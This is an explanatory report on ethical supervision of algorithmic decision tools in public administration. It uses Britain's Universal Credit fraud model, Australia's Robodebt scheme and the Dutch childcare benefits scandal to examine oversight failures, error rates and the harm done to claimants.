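# Ethical supervision of AI in public administration, and the social consequences when it is missing

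## What counts as AI in government, and what does supervising it mean?

Governments make many decisions about people, such as whether a family qualifies for housing support, how many hours of home care a frail man receives, and which visa applicant must come in for an interview. Software now makes some of these decisions and helps officials make many others. A *decision tool* is software that makes a government decision about a person, or gives an official a score, flag or recommendation to use in making that decision. *Ethical supervision* is the continuing duty and power to check whether such a tool is lawful, accurate, fair and justified, and to correct or stop it.

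Governments have adopted AI faster than they have set up supervision of it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed its members for *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). Of the 36 that took part, 35 used AI somewhere in government. Only 14 required a risk assessment before a system went into use, 12 had internal committees to review AI systems, and 11 audited them afterwards. The figures describe 2023 and 2024, and several countries have tightened their rules since. Much of the use is harmless office work, such as sorting documents, that involves no decisions about people.

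### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

The oldest decision tools follow fixed rules that people have written into code. A program that works out a benefit payment from a formula in the legislation is the standard example in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide from the office that handles complaints about Australian federal agencies. Anyone with access to the code can, in principle, see why it produced a result. But programmers can still miscode the law, thousands of rules can interact in ways that nobody understands, and a rule that looks neutral can harm one group more than others. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

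To train a model, a program searches past cases with known outcomes for patterns. The model then uses those patterns, instead of a rule someone wrote, to calculate a number for each new case. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has such a model for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants who cannot pay their bills before the first payment can ask for an advance. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool. This probability is a *risk score*. Experts can inspect some models of this type. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and auditors can see which facts raise a score. Other models are too complex to read, so auditors have to run test cases and examine the results.

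Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The British Home Office has piloted one that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials deciding the claims. An outside company has usually trained the model, so the agency cannot inspect the training or assume that a model that performs well in general will do the agency's work well. New York City's chatbot for business owners, for example, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

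Scholars have long disagreed about whether systems that follow fixed rules count as AI. Public debate mostly ignores the differences between the three kinds of system, and research is little better. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 much-cited papers on AI in government and could not tell what kind of system 50 of them were about. In *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a review of 200 government uses, the OECD counted all three kinds as AI and found language models less common than the older techniques.

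For supervision, whether a tool is called AI matters less than how it affects people. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers fixed rules, trained models and language models if the tool replaces or assists an official's judgement in a decision affecting someone's rights or interests. The directive does not cover a simple check that an applicant is 18 where the regulations plainly require it.

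The Australian government's main policy, last revised in December 2025, covers only AI. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, the MP Kate Chaney (2026) objects that it therefore misses most of the government's decision tools, which use no AI. A policy limited to AI would also have missed one of the worst cases, Robodebt, the unlawful welfare-debt scheme that ran on fixed rules from 2016 to 2019 and affected more than 400,000 people.

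### Who decides, and who checks

An *automated decision* takes effect without an official judging the individual case. In *decision support*, an official considers the tool's output and then decides. But an official may accept a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it (a habit called *automation bias*), which makes the decision effectively automated. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of police in Durham, England, who used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. The regulator advises treating a tool as automated decision-making wherever officials rely on it heavily.

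The DWP's process combines automated and human decisions. An official decides every request that the model flags, without seeing the score or learning that the model made the referral, and the department mixes in randomly chosen requests. This is a thoughtful safeguard because officials cannot defer to a score they have not seen. On this basis, the department states that the model makes no automated decisions. Yet requests are approved automatically if no fraud control flags them, so only refusals require a person. That arrangement is defensible because a wrong approval costs the public some money, while a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food or rent.

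Supervision happens at three levels. In *case review*, an official checks the tool's output in one case, an arrangement often called a "human in the loop". In *institutional supervision*, the agency that runs the system checks it as a whole, before and during use. *External supervision* comes from outside the agency: regulators, auditors, ombudsmen, courts and parliaments.

None of these kinds of supervision can replace the others. An official reviewing a single file may spot a mistake in it, but can't see from that file that the tool refers too many people from one group. The DWP found such a pattern when it analysed a year of referrals for its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The model referred some age groups more often than the comparison group, even though those referrals were less often correct. It also referred foreign nationals more often than UK nationals,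 while officials refused the two groups' referred requests at about the same rate. The department decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime. That may well have been reasonable, but the department was judging its own tool, and age was the only characteristic protected by equality law on which it had data. Outside bodies are more independent, but they tend to get involved late and to depend on the agency for information.

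How much checking a tool needs depends on the stakes. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) calls for formal, fail-safe procedures where a tool could seriously affect people's rights, and accepts lighter ones elsewhere.

### One claim, from data to appeal

Suppose Ines, a cleaner who has stopped work because of a back injury, claims housing support from an agency. She and the agency are invented, but each step in the example has real counterparts.

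Before she applies, the agency has trained a fraud model on five years of old claims that officials had marked as honest or fraudulent. If those officials looked harder at some neighbourhoods than at others, they found more fraud there, and the model's scores will reflect that extra scrutiny. Institutional supervision can act at this stage, when it costs least, through testing, legal advice and an *impact assessment*, which is a written analysis, made before the tool is used, of whom it may harm, how, and whether its use is justified. A regulator can ask to see the assessment. A journalist can find out that the tool exists if the country keeps an *algorithm register*, a public list of the government's decision tools, but the OECD counted only six member countries that had one.

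Ines sends in her form. Fixed rules confirm her address and calculate what she is due. A data match with the tax office then shows two employers where she declared one, because the cleaning company she works for changed its legal name in March and appears twice. The model gives her claim a score of 0.81, and the agency refers every claim scoring above 0.75 to an official. When the agency's managers chose that cut-off, which looks like a technical setting, they decided how many people to put under suspicion.

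At case review, the official opens a one-page summary that a language model has made from 40 pages of correspondence. The summary leaves out a letter from the employer explaining the new name. If the official read the whole file or telephoned Ines, they would find the mistake in minutes and clear the claim. That would be an *override*, an official's decision to replace the tool's result with another. For the real asylum tool, Home Office minister Alex Norris stated in the parliamentary answer *Asylum* (2026) that officials must read all the evidence in a case as well as the summary. Ines's official, who has thirty files to finish by the evening, relies on the summary and refuses the claim.

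The contents of the refusal letter determine what she can do next. She can disprove "You did not declare a second employer", but not "Our checks identified a risk". She appeals, and by the time a tribunal finds in her favour five months later, she owes rent.

The ruling corrects only one claim. Other people whose employers changed their names will keep getting high scores until somebody at the agency counts the successful appeals and asks why there are so many, or an ombudsman notices several similar complaints. The mistake can also affect later scores. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), a diagram of the British process at that time, shows the result of each review going back into the algorithm. If Ines's file is still marked as a detected fraud, the next version of the model will train on the official's mistake.

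### False positives and false negatives

Ines is a *false positive*, a person the tool flags who has done nothing wrong. A *false negative* is a fraudulent claim that the tool misses. A good headline figure can obscure both kinds of error, as the following invented example shows. Of 10,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 350 (false positives) |
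| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 9,450 |

The tool is right about 9,600 claims, or 96%, and catches three-quarters of the fraud, but seven in ten of the people it flags are honest. This happens when fraud is rare, because even a small error rate among thousands of honest people produces more false flags than there are fraudsters. A tool that never flagged anybody would be right about 98% of the same claims, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a tool works.

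Lowering the cut-off catches more fraud but also wrongly flags more honest people. No setting is right for every purpose. In child protection, for example, a false negative may leave a child in danger.

These errors are harder to count in practice than in a table, because nobody has a list of the true answers. The DWP treats a referral as correct if an official went on to refuse the payment, so an official who wrongly refuses an honest person makes the model look more accurate. False negatives are even harder to detect, because no one looks closely at the requests that go through. Sending a random sample of requests to officials, as the DWP does, is one of the few ways to estimate them.

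### Why a government's position differs from a company's

Companies score people too, and their tools make the same kinds of mistake. But a customer whom one insurer turns down can usually try another, while Ines cannot take her welfare claim anywhere else. Chaney points out that people often cannot opt out of government decisions in general, and that these decisions cover whole populations.

The state can also compel people, for example by demanding information, stopping an income, recovering an alleged debt or deporting someone. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Ioannis Kastanas and Georgios Pavlidis, 2025) argues that public bodies must therefore meet a higher standard of justification than private ones. That standard includes a duty to give reasons. An official who refuses a benefit generally has to explain why, while a shop that turns a customer away rarely does, and citing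 the computer's result does not count as a reason. An agency cannot pass this duty to a supplier either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide holds agencies to the same principles whether they build a tool or buy it.

Kastanas and Pavlidis describe applicants for welfare and visas as often being in a structurally weaker position. Many are poor, ill or new to the language, which makes an appeal harder to bring and a delay harder to withstand. The DWP reports that its model delays legitimate advances by a median of one day, which would be trivial for most payments but matters more to people who asked for an advance because they could not cover their bills.

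### What "ethical" adds to "lawful"

Ethical supervision means checking whether a tool is lawful, and also whether it is fair to the people it affects, whether the burden on them is proportionate to the aim, and whether the tool is worth using at all. Fairness and proportionality overlap with law, since most countries forbid discrimination and European administrative law requires proportionality. But a tool may still treat people badly in ways that no court would rule unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide advises against automation that breaks the law, and also against automation that would make decisions less accurate or seriously damage public confidence.

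Whether a tool is worth using gets the least attention. The DWP calls its advances model a "reasonable and proportionate" control, partly because it finds risky requests about three times as well as random selection. But Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports a letter to MPs in which the department's top official put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The department pays out some £800 million in advances a year. The savings figure excludes any fraud the checks deter, and a small saving may still justify a one-day delay, but it would be a poor return if the tool left honest people unable to pay their rent. Few governments can weigh a tool's savings against its harms. Only 10 of the 36 in the OECD's survey had measured the effects of any of their uses of AI, though half said evidence of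 likely savings guided their decisions to adopt it.

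## How did Australia's Robodebt raise hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts?

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from about 433,000 people based on a calculation that could not show whether they owed it. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, was meant to find people who had earned more than they declared while on benefits. In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses, and in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) she called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

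### How averaging creates a debt

Australia's Social Security Act requires officials to calculate a person's benefit from what they actually earned in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. But the tax office held only a total from each employer, covering a period of up to a full financial year. Robodebt's software divided that total equally among the fortnights in the period and compared the average with what the person had declared. If the average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the software calculated an overpayment.

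In a simplified, invented example, Tom packs fruit from July to December and earns $1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights (all sums are in Australian dollars). When the work ends, he draws benefit for the next 13 fortnights and correctly declares that he is earning nothing. His employer reports $19,500 for the year, which averages $750 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
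|---|---|---|
| What Tom earned | $1,500 | $0 |
| What averaging assumes he earned | $750 | $750 |
| Is he on benefit? | No | Yes |
| False overpayment | None | $300 |

Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. At $750 a fortnight, Tom would lose half of the $600 above that threshold, or $300. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $3,900, although he declared everything correctly. A 10% penalty, which officials called a "recovery fee", could add another $390.

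If the employer had stated that Tom worked only from July to December, the software would have divided his earnings by 13 and found nothing wrong. But employers did not have to give the tax office dates more exact than the financial year. Averaging also works for someone who earns the same wage all year. Officials had occasionally used it before Robodebt, often when the recipient agreed that it matched their real earnings. It fails for people with irregular work, including many who need benefits for part of a year.

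### How the department removed the checks

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, already compared its records with the tax office's, a practice the privacy regulator, the OAIC, traces to a pilot in 2001. Officers treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they picked about 20,000 files that looked most likely to involve a large overpayment. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to report what it had paid and when. They could raise a debt only after these checks.

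Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax figure as correct unless the recipient could disprove it. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. In the letters, it told people to go online and explain the mismatch.

Many people had no way to prove their past earnings. Some letters asked about earnings from five years earlier, while the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business or were unhelpful. The Royal Commission found that officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters because the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Other letters went to addresses people had left years before. If nobody replied, the software averaged the income and raised a debt.

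Replying did not always prevent averaging. Some people logged on and confirmed their employer's accurate total for the year, without any warning that the software would then average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation either. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The software also had faults that more time for testing might have exposed. It sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice, as in the invented example of Ines's housing claim.

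Human Services defended the letters by pointing out that about 80% of them had led to a debt, and critics turned this into a "20 per cent error rate", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The critics' figure was too low because the 80% included debts based only on income averaging. Human Services was therefore counting false debts as evidence that its letters were accurate.

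Robodebt collected the money by cutting people's current benefits, taking their tax refunds and sending in debt collectors. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

### Who could have stopped it

Human Services had evidence against averaging before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department notes that in 2014 Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and that just over 95% differed. That figure does not show how large the differences were, but it should have been enough to halt the project. The managers developing the project were under pressure to find savings and had misread a section of the Act that permits averaging only in particular circumstances.

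A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law and policy. Its lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaged debts might not be consistent with the legislation, and in January 2015 one of its officials strongly advised a deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, against the plan. When Social Services objected, Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from a draft briefing for ministers.

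The version that reached Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, still said that the plan would need a change in the law. He signed it on 20 February 2015 and agreed that officials should work on that change. By 3 March they had written a budget proposal that did not mention averaging, said that no legislation was needed and falsely claimed that income would be assessed in the same way as before. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. An honest proposal would have had to ask Parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had already received benefits, which the Royal Commission thought would certainly have met opposition. The package containing Robodebt was also meant to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through that one measure.

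Two inquiries have differed over who was to blame for misleading the cabinet. The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed it to happen because he never asked why the legal problem had disappeared within weeks. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and kept silent. It referred both of them and four other people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That body's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal. It cleared Morrison and Campbell of corruption. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to see that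 the advice was misleading.

Morrison (2026) maintains in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that this clears him of misleading cabinet. It does weaken the case against him personally, but the NACC was looking for corruption, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

Once the scheme was under way, bad news about it rarely reached senior officials. In a 2015 trial, about 60% of recipients did not respond, far more than the budget plan had assumed. Officials drafted a briefing on the results for Campbell but decided not to send it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors in early 2016 that the new process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She wrote directly to Campbell in January 2017, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell did not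 engage with her concerns.

By then newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, in December 2016 to explain what was wrong with averaging. Tudge could have investigated the problem or raised it with more senior colleagues. He improved parts of the process but left averaging and the burden of proof unchanged, partly because he believed the cabinet's decision bound him. He also used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of his power.

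In the same weeks, an acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging, which the department had never obtained. The Royal Commission found that Campbell ordered staff to stop work on the request because she feared the Commonwealth Ombudsman would discover that the scheme was unlawful.

#### The ombudsman and the tribunal

The Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017, which was the best early chance for an outside body to end the scheme. Social Services first gave his office a new internal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no supporting law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the plan to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

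Deception does not fully explain the Ombudsman's conduct, because by this point he had two contradictory legal opinions, and the Royal Commission found the officials' explanation unconvincing on its face. He nevertheless chose not to question the legality of averaging in his April 2017 report, which Human Services staff had helped to shape, and concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then quoted him to journalists, academics and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was sound, so the weak investigation did more harm than no investigation would have done.

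Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, were setting aside some debts on appeal because an average cannot prove what anyone earned in a given fortnight. If Human Services disagreed, it should have referred the rulings to Social Services, which could have sought a clear answer by appealing to a higher level of the tribunal. Instead, Human Services corrected the debts of the people who had appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Appealing also required confidence and some understanding of a calculation that the department's letters did not explain.

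One ruling did reach Social Services in mid-2018, and prompted it to ask a private law firm, Clayton Utz, for an opinion. That August, the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Officials did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

#### The court cases

Two applications to the Federal Court in 2019 forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that the debt had no legal basis. Human Services recalculated it as zero, hoping the case would end before a judge could rule on averaging, but it also took the lawyers' suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. Social Services' own lawyers had raised much the same objection nearly five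 years earlier.

The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November 2019 the minister for government services announced that the department would stop raising debts on that basis.

### What it did to people

The Royal Commission concluded that the government had traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". Its evidence includes families who got debt notices at Christmas and people who first heard of their debt from a collector. Some recipients had been overpaid, and a later recalculation from real earnings showed that some owed at least as much as the government had taken. They too had received demands with no legal basis and could not find out how officials had calculated the sum. Others paid money they did not owe because they could not face disputing it.

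Several people died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two such deaths in which relatives named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a full review of the scheme. The department had known since 2015 that one man who died had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, but his file lacked the marker for vulnerable recipients that it should have had. The internal inquiry into his death looked mainly at whether staff had followed procedure.

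Suicide usually has more than one cause, and the evidence does not allow a reliable count of the deaths to which Robodebt contributed. However, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving compensation for the scheme's victims, refers to "many documented cases" of deaths connected to these debts. The settlement covers people close to someone who died if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result and can show that the debt materially contributed to the death.

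### What it cost

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion and collected about $751 million of it from some 381,000 people, according to Beach. In May 2020, the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose part of a class action. It settled that case for a further $112 million, and a judge approved the settlement in 2021.

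The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. The parties reached a new settlement before that claim went to trial, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

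The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Those who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed $1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can take $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury. People who received a letter and sent in payslips, and so never had a debt raised by averaging, get nothing, however much distress the letter caused. *New robodebt class action settlement*, from Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027. Payments after individual assessment are due to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

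The New Daily also reports that the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that, so most of the "cost" seems to be money the government never had a right to. Excluding those debts, the settlements still cost about $660 million, and the department also had to hire staff when its online system failed. The scheme never produced the savings ministers had promised.

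No official has been prosecuted over the corruption findings. The watchdog decided not to refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to it could not be used in a criminal court.

### Was Robodebt AI?

Robodebt used only fixed rules, which many people would not call AI, and a clerk with a calculator could have reproduced Tom's debt. One could therefore argue that the case is about bad government and holds few lessons about AI. This is partly right, because a better algorithm would not have helped while officials were hiding legal advice from the people who needed it.

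Automation still mattered because it made the scheme cheap enough to run on hundreds of thousands of people and removed the officers who used to telephone an employer before raising a debt. But putting officials back did not stop the unlawful debts. Staff had already used averaging in a manual version of the programme from July 2015. In 2017 Tudge added a manual step before the software could average anyone's income, yet unlawful debts continued until November 2019. An official who checks a case against an unlawful rule will approve an unlawful result, so case review could not replace the missing institutional supervision.

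The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) treated automation as a problem in its own right and recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Unlawful decisions may be harder to detect when AI is involved. In 2014, lawyers could see from a short description of averaging that it conflicted with the Act. A trained model that had learned to flag irregular earnings as suspicious might do similar damage without containing any rule for a lawyer to read.

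## What part did algorithms play in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Between 2013 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a trained model to choose which families' childcare benefits its officials should check. During those years, and for several years before, the authority also wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their benefits and demanded back sums that could exceed €100,000. The affair brought down the government in January 2021. The model did discriminate, but the debts were so large because officials applied a harsh rule by hand, a cause left out when campaigners and journalists describe the affair, as they often do, as the work of a racist algorithm.

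Childcare benefit covers part of what parents spend on nurseries and childminders. About 583,000 households received it in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority. The tax authority's benefits service pays in advance and checks claims later. Politicians chose this design to help parents quickly, but it leaves room for fraud and for honest mistakes that are discovered only after a family has spent the money.

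### How the model chose families

The fullest official account of the model is the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament. Staff at the benefits service built the model in 2013 from thousands of applications that officials had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. The model learned which features were associated with errors and gave each a weight. The features included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. Paying a small share of the childcare bill often raised an applicant's score a lot, because officials had found more errors among parents who paid little.

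Another feature recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Staff had noticed more errors in applications from foreigners, some of whom struggled with the forms. They were also reacting to the "Bulgarian fraud", in which criminals brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Not being Dutch raised an applicant's score, though never enough by itself to make it high. The AP found that the model counted a parent with Dutch and Turkish nationality simply as Dutch, so a second nationality did not affect the score. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), however, reported that a second nationality affected parents' chances of getting the benefit.

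Every month the model gave each new or changed application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. Until they finished, the service held back a new applicant's first payment, sometimes for months. Parents already on the benefit kept their existing payments but had to wait for any increase.

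The officials saw neither the score nor the reason for it. Amnesty International, in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), condemned this as a "black box" without meaningful human oversight. Yet hiding the score can be a safeguard, as it is at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, if someone else checks which families the model keeps selecting. Nobody at the Dutch benefits service did this properly until late 2019.

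When the service finally analysed the 1,000 highest scores, it found too many city dwellers, people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000. The ministry attributed this partly to the benefit itself, which pays most to families on low incomes, but it could not rule out bias. It also conceded that staff had evaluated the model's technical performance and yield without thinking enough about its purpose or overall results. The service approved a data protection impact assessment in March 2021, eight months after it scrapped the model.

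#### Did the model teach itself to discriminate?

Amnesty International argued that the model's self-learning created a "discriminatory loop". This was a real danger because the service retrained the model on the results of checks the model had prompted, and some of those results were wrong. Officials could reduce a correct benefit because a parent had not sent a document or the service had failed to file it properly.

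For nationality, however, the loop seems to have had the opposite effect. The ministry reported that the feature lost weight over the years as the model was trained on more correct applications from foreigners. Staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The service had also checked some randomly chosen applications, which helps to correct a skewed sample. This is the ministry's account of its own model, and the AP could not confirm how the model worked before March 2016 because nobody had documented the earlier training. The scorecards the AP obtained do confirm that the feature was gone by October 2018.

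### How a small error became a large debt

The benefits service intended the model to protect parents from large debts by catching mistakes early in the year. It often had the opposite effect because of how officials read the law. If parents could not prove they had paid their full childcare bill, officials decided they had no right to any benefit for that year.

Suppose Mara, a single mother, has a childminder who charges €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,500 and she pays the other €1,500. When she asks for more hours, the model gives her request a score of 0.86, and it goes to an official who does not know why it was selected. The official asks for her contract, invoices and bank statements, which show payments of only €11,800 because she once paid €200 in cash and kept no receipt. Under the all-or-nothing rule she has to repay the full €10,500, whereas a proportionate rule would reduce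 her benefit by €175. Officials may also check earlier years.

Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. It reversed its position only in October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed proportionate decisions. The rule that ruined families was therefore an interpretation, which officials or judges could have abandoned much earlier without waiting for parliament.

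Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes what such a debt did to one family. In 2012 Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, received a letter demanding that she repay more than €100,000 in childcare benefits going back to 2008. She assumed it was a mistake she could clear up, but that took nine years. The debt and her mother's cancer brought on depression and burnout, and she separated from her children's father.

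The model cannot have flagged her, because her letter came a year before the benefits service began using it. Why the tax authority picked her remains unclear. Politico suggests that her twins, who entitled her to more support, or her Surinamese roots may have played a part.

### The fraud team and the blacklist

Many other parents came under suspicion because of the nursery or childminding agency they used. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to find organised fraud. The team usually started from a tip, from a source such as the police or a local health service, that a childcare business was helping parents to cheat. It then listed the parents who used that business, often with their nationalities. Unlike the model, these lists included the second nationality of Dutch citizens.

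The AP found that the team sometimes looked up parents' risk scores to add to a tip, but did not use the model to choose its cases. The team did use nationality more crudely. In two investigations, it asked for the details of every applicant of a particular nationality. In an internal email, one employee proposed listing applications by "ethnicity" to see whether anything looked odd. The tax authority later said the employee had meant nationality.

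Dutch News (2019) reported that a nursery in Almere had noticed that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. A suspicious official could produce that result with a database and a spreadsheet, without a trained model.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of possible fraudsters, for both taxes and benefits. It listed 270,000 people, including some of the parents caught up in the childcare scandal, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Officials entered unproven suspicions alongside credible ones, and people could not find out why they were listed or defend themselves. Politico reports that being listed also raised a parent's score in the benefits model. If so, an unproven suspicion could lead to a benefits check, and neither the parent nor the official doing the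 check would know what had prompted it.

### Warnings, fines and the fall of the government

In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the benefits service about the nationality feature. After hearing its explanation, he concluded that the selection rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The service should then have checked who was being selected, but it did not do so for another six years.

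In April 2017 somebody tipped off the AP that officials were recording parents' second nationalities. The tax authority replied that it held no such data on Dutch parents and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Two years later the head of the benefits service admitted that the reply had been wrong or incomplete. The service still held the second nationalities of more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, although it should have deleted them in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the service in 2017 for treating parents disproportionately harshly. In February 2018 he began investigating its risk profiles, but he stopped that December. As in the Robodebt case, outside bodies lost years partly because they depended on the agency for the facts.

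The AP published its findings in July 2020. It ruled that the service had broken the law by keeping second nationalities, by using nationality in the model and by using it to look for organised fraud. The last two were also discriminatory. Officials had stopped using the model eight months earlier because the service needed its staff to deal with a growing pile of complaints and objections.

The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million in April 2022 for the blacklist. The fines probably had little financial effect, because one part of the state was paying another.

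Parliament had more effect. In December 2020 a committee of MPs concluded that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". Prime minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the following month (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021). However, an election was only two months away, and Rutte returned to office after it.

### How many people were harmed?

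By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). These are the best official figures, but the number of people the state agreed to compensate may be quite different from the number it wronged.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises NRC's evidence, which came from seven insiders and internal documents. The government had recognised many parents as victims because it assumed the tax authority had stopped their benefit without first writing to them. Records of the letters existed, but junior ministers blocked their use, partly because they feared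 seeming to mistreat parents again.

Sandra Palmen, the junior minister now in charge of compensation, rejected the report as wrong and incomplete in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not how a parent replied or whether an official treated the case fairly. Her argument is a good reason not to subtract 20,000 from the total, but it doesn't show that the total is right. Palmen has ruled out reassessing the files because it would delay the remaining payments and frighten parents who were promised they could keep the money, so the true number of victims will probably never be known.

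#### The children taken into care

Dutch courts have removed more than 3,500 children from families that the scandal had pushed into financial trouble, and only an estimated 5% have returned, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck's two daughters went into foster care, one at three months old. The placements were supposed to be temporary while the parents sorted out their finances, but the girls came home only in 2025 and 2026, after more than ten years.

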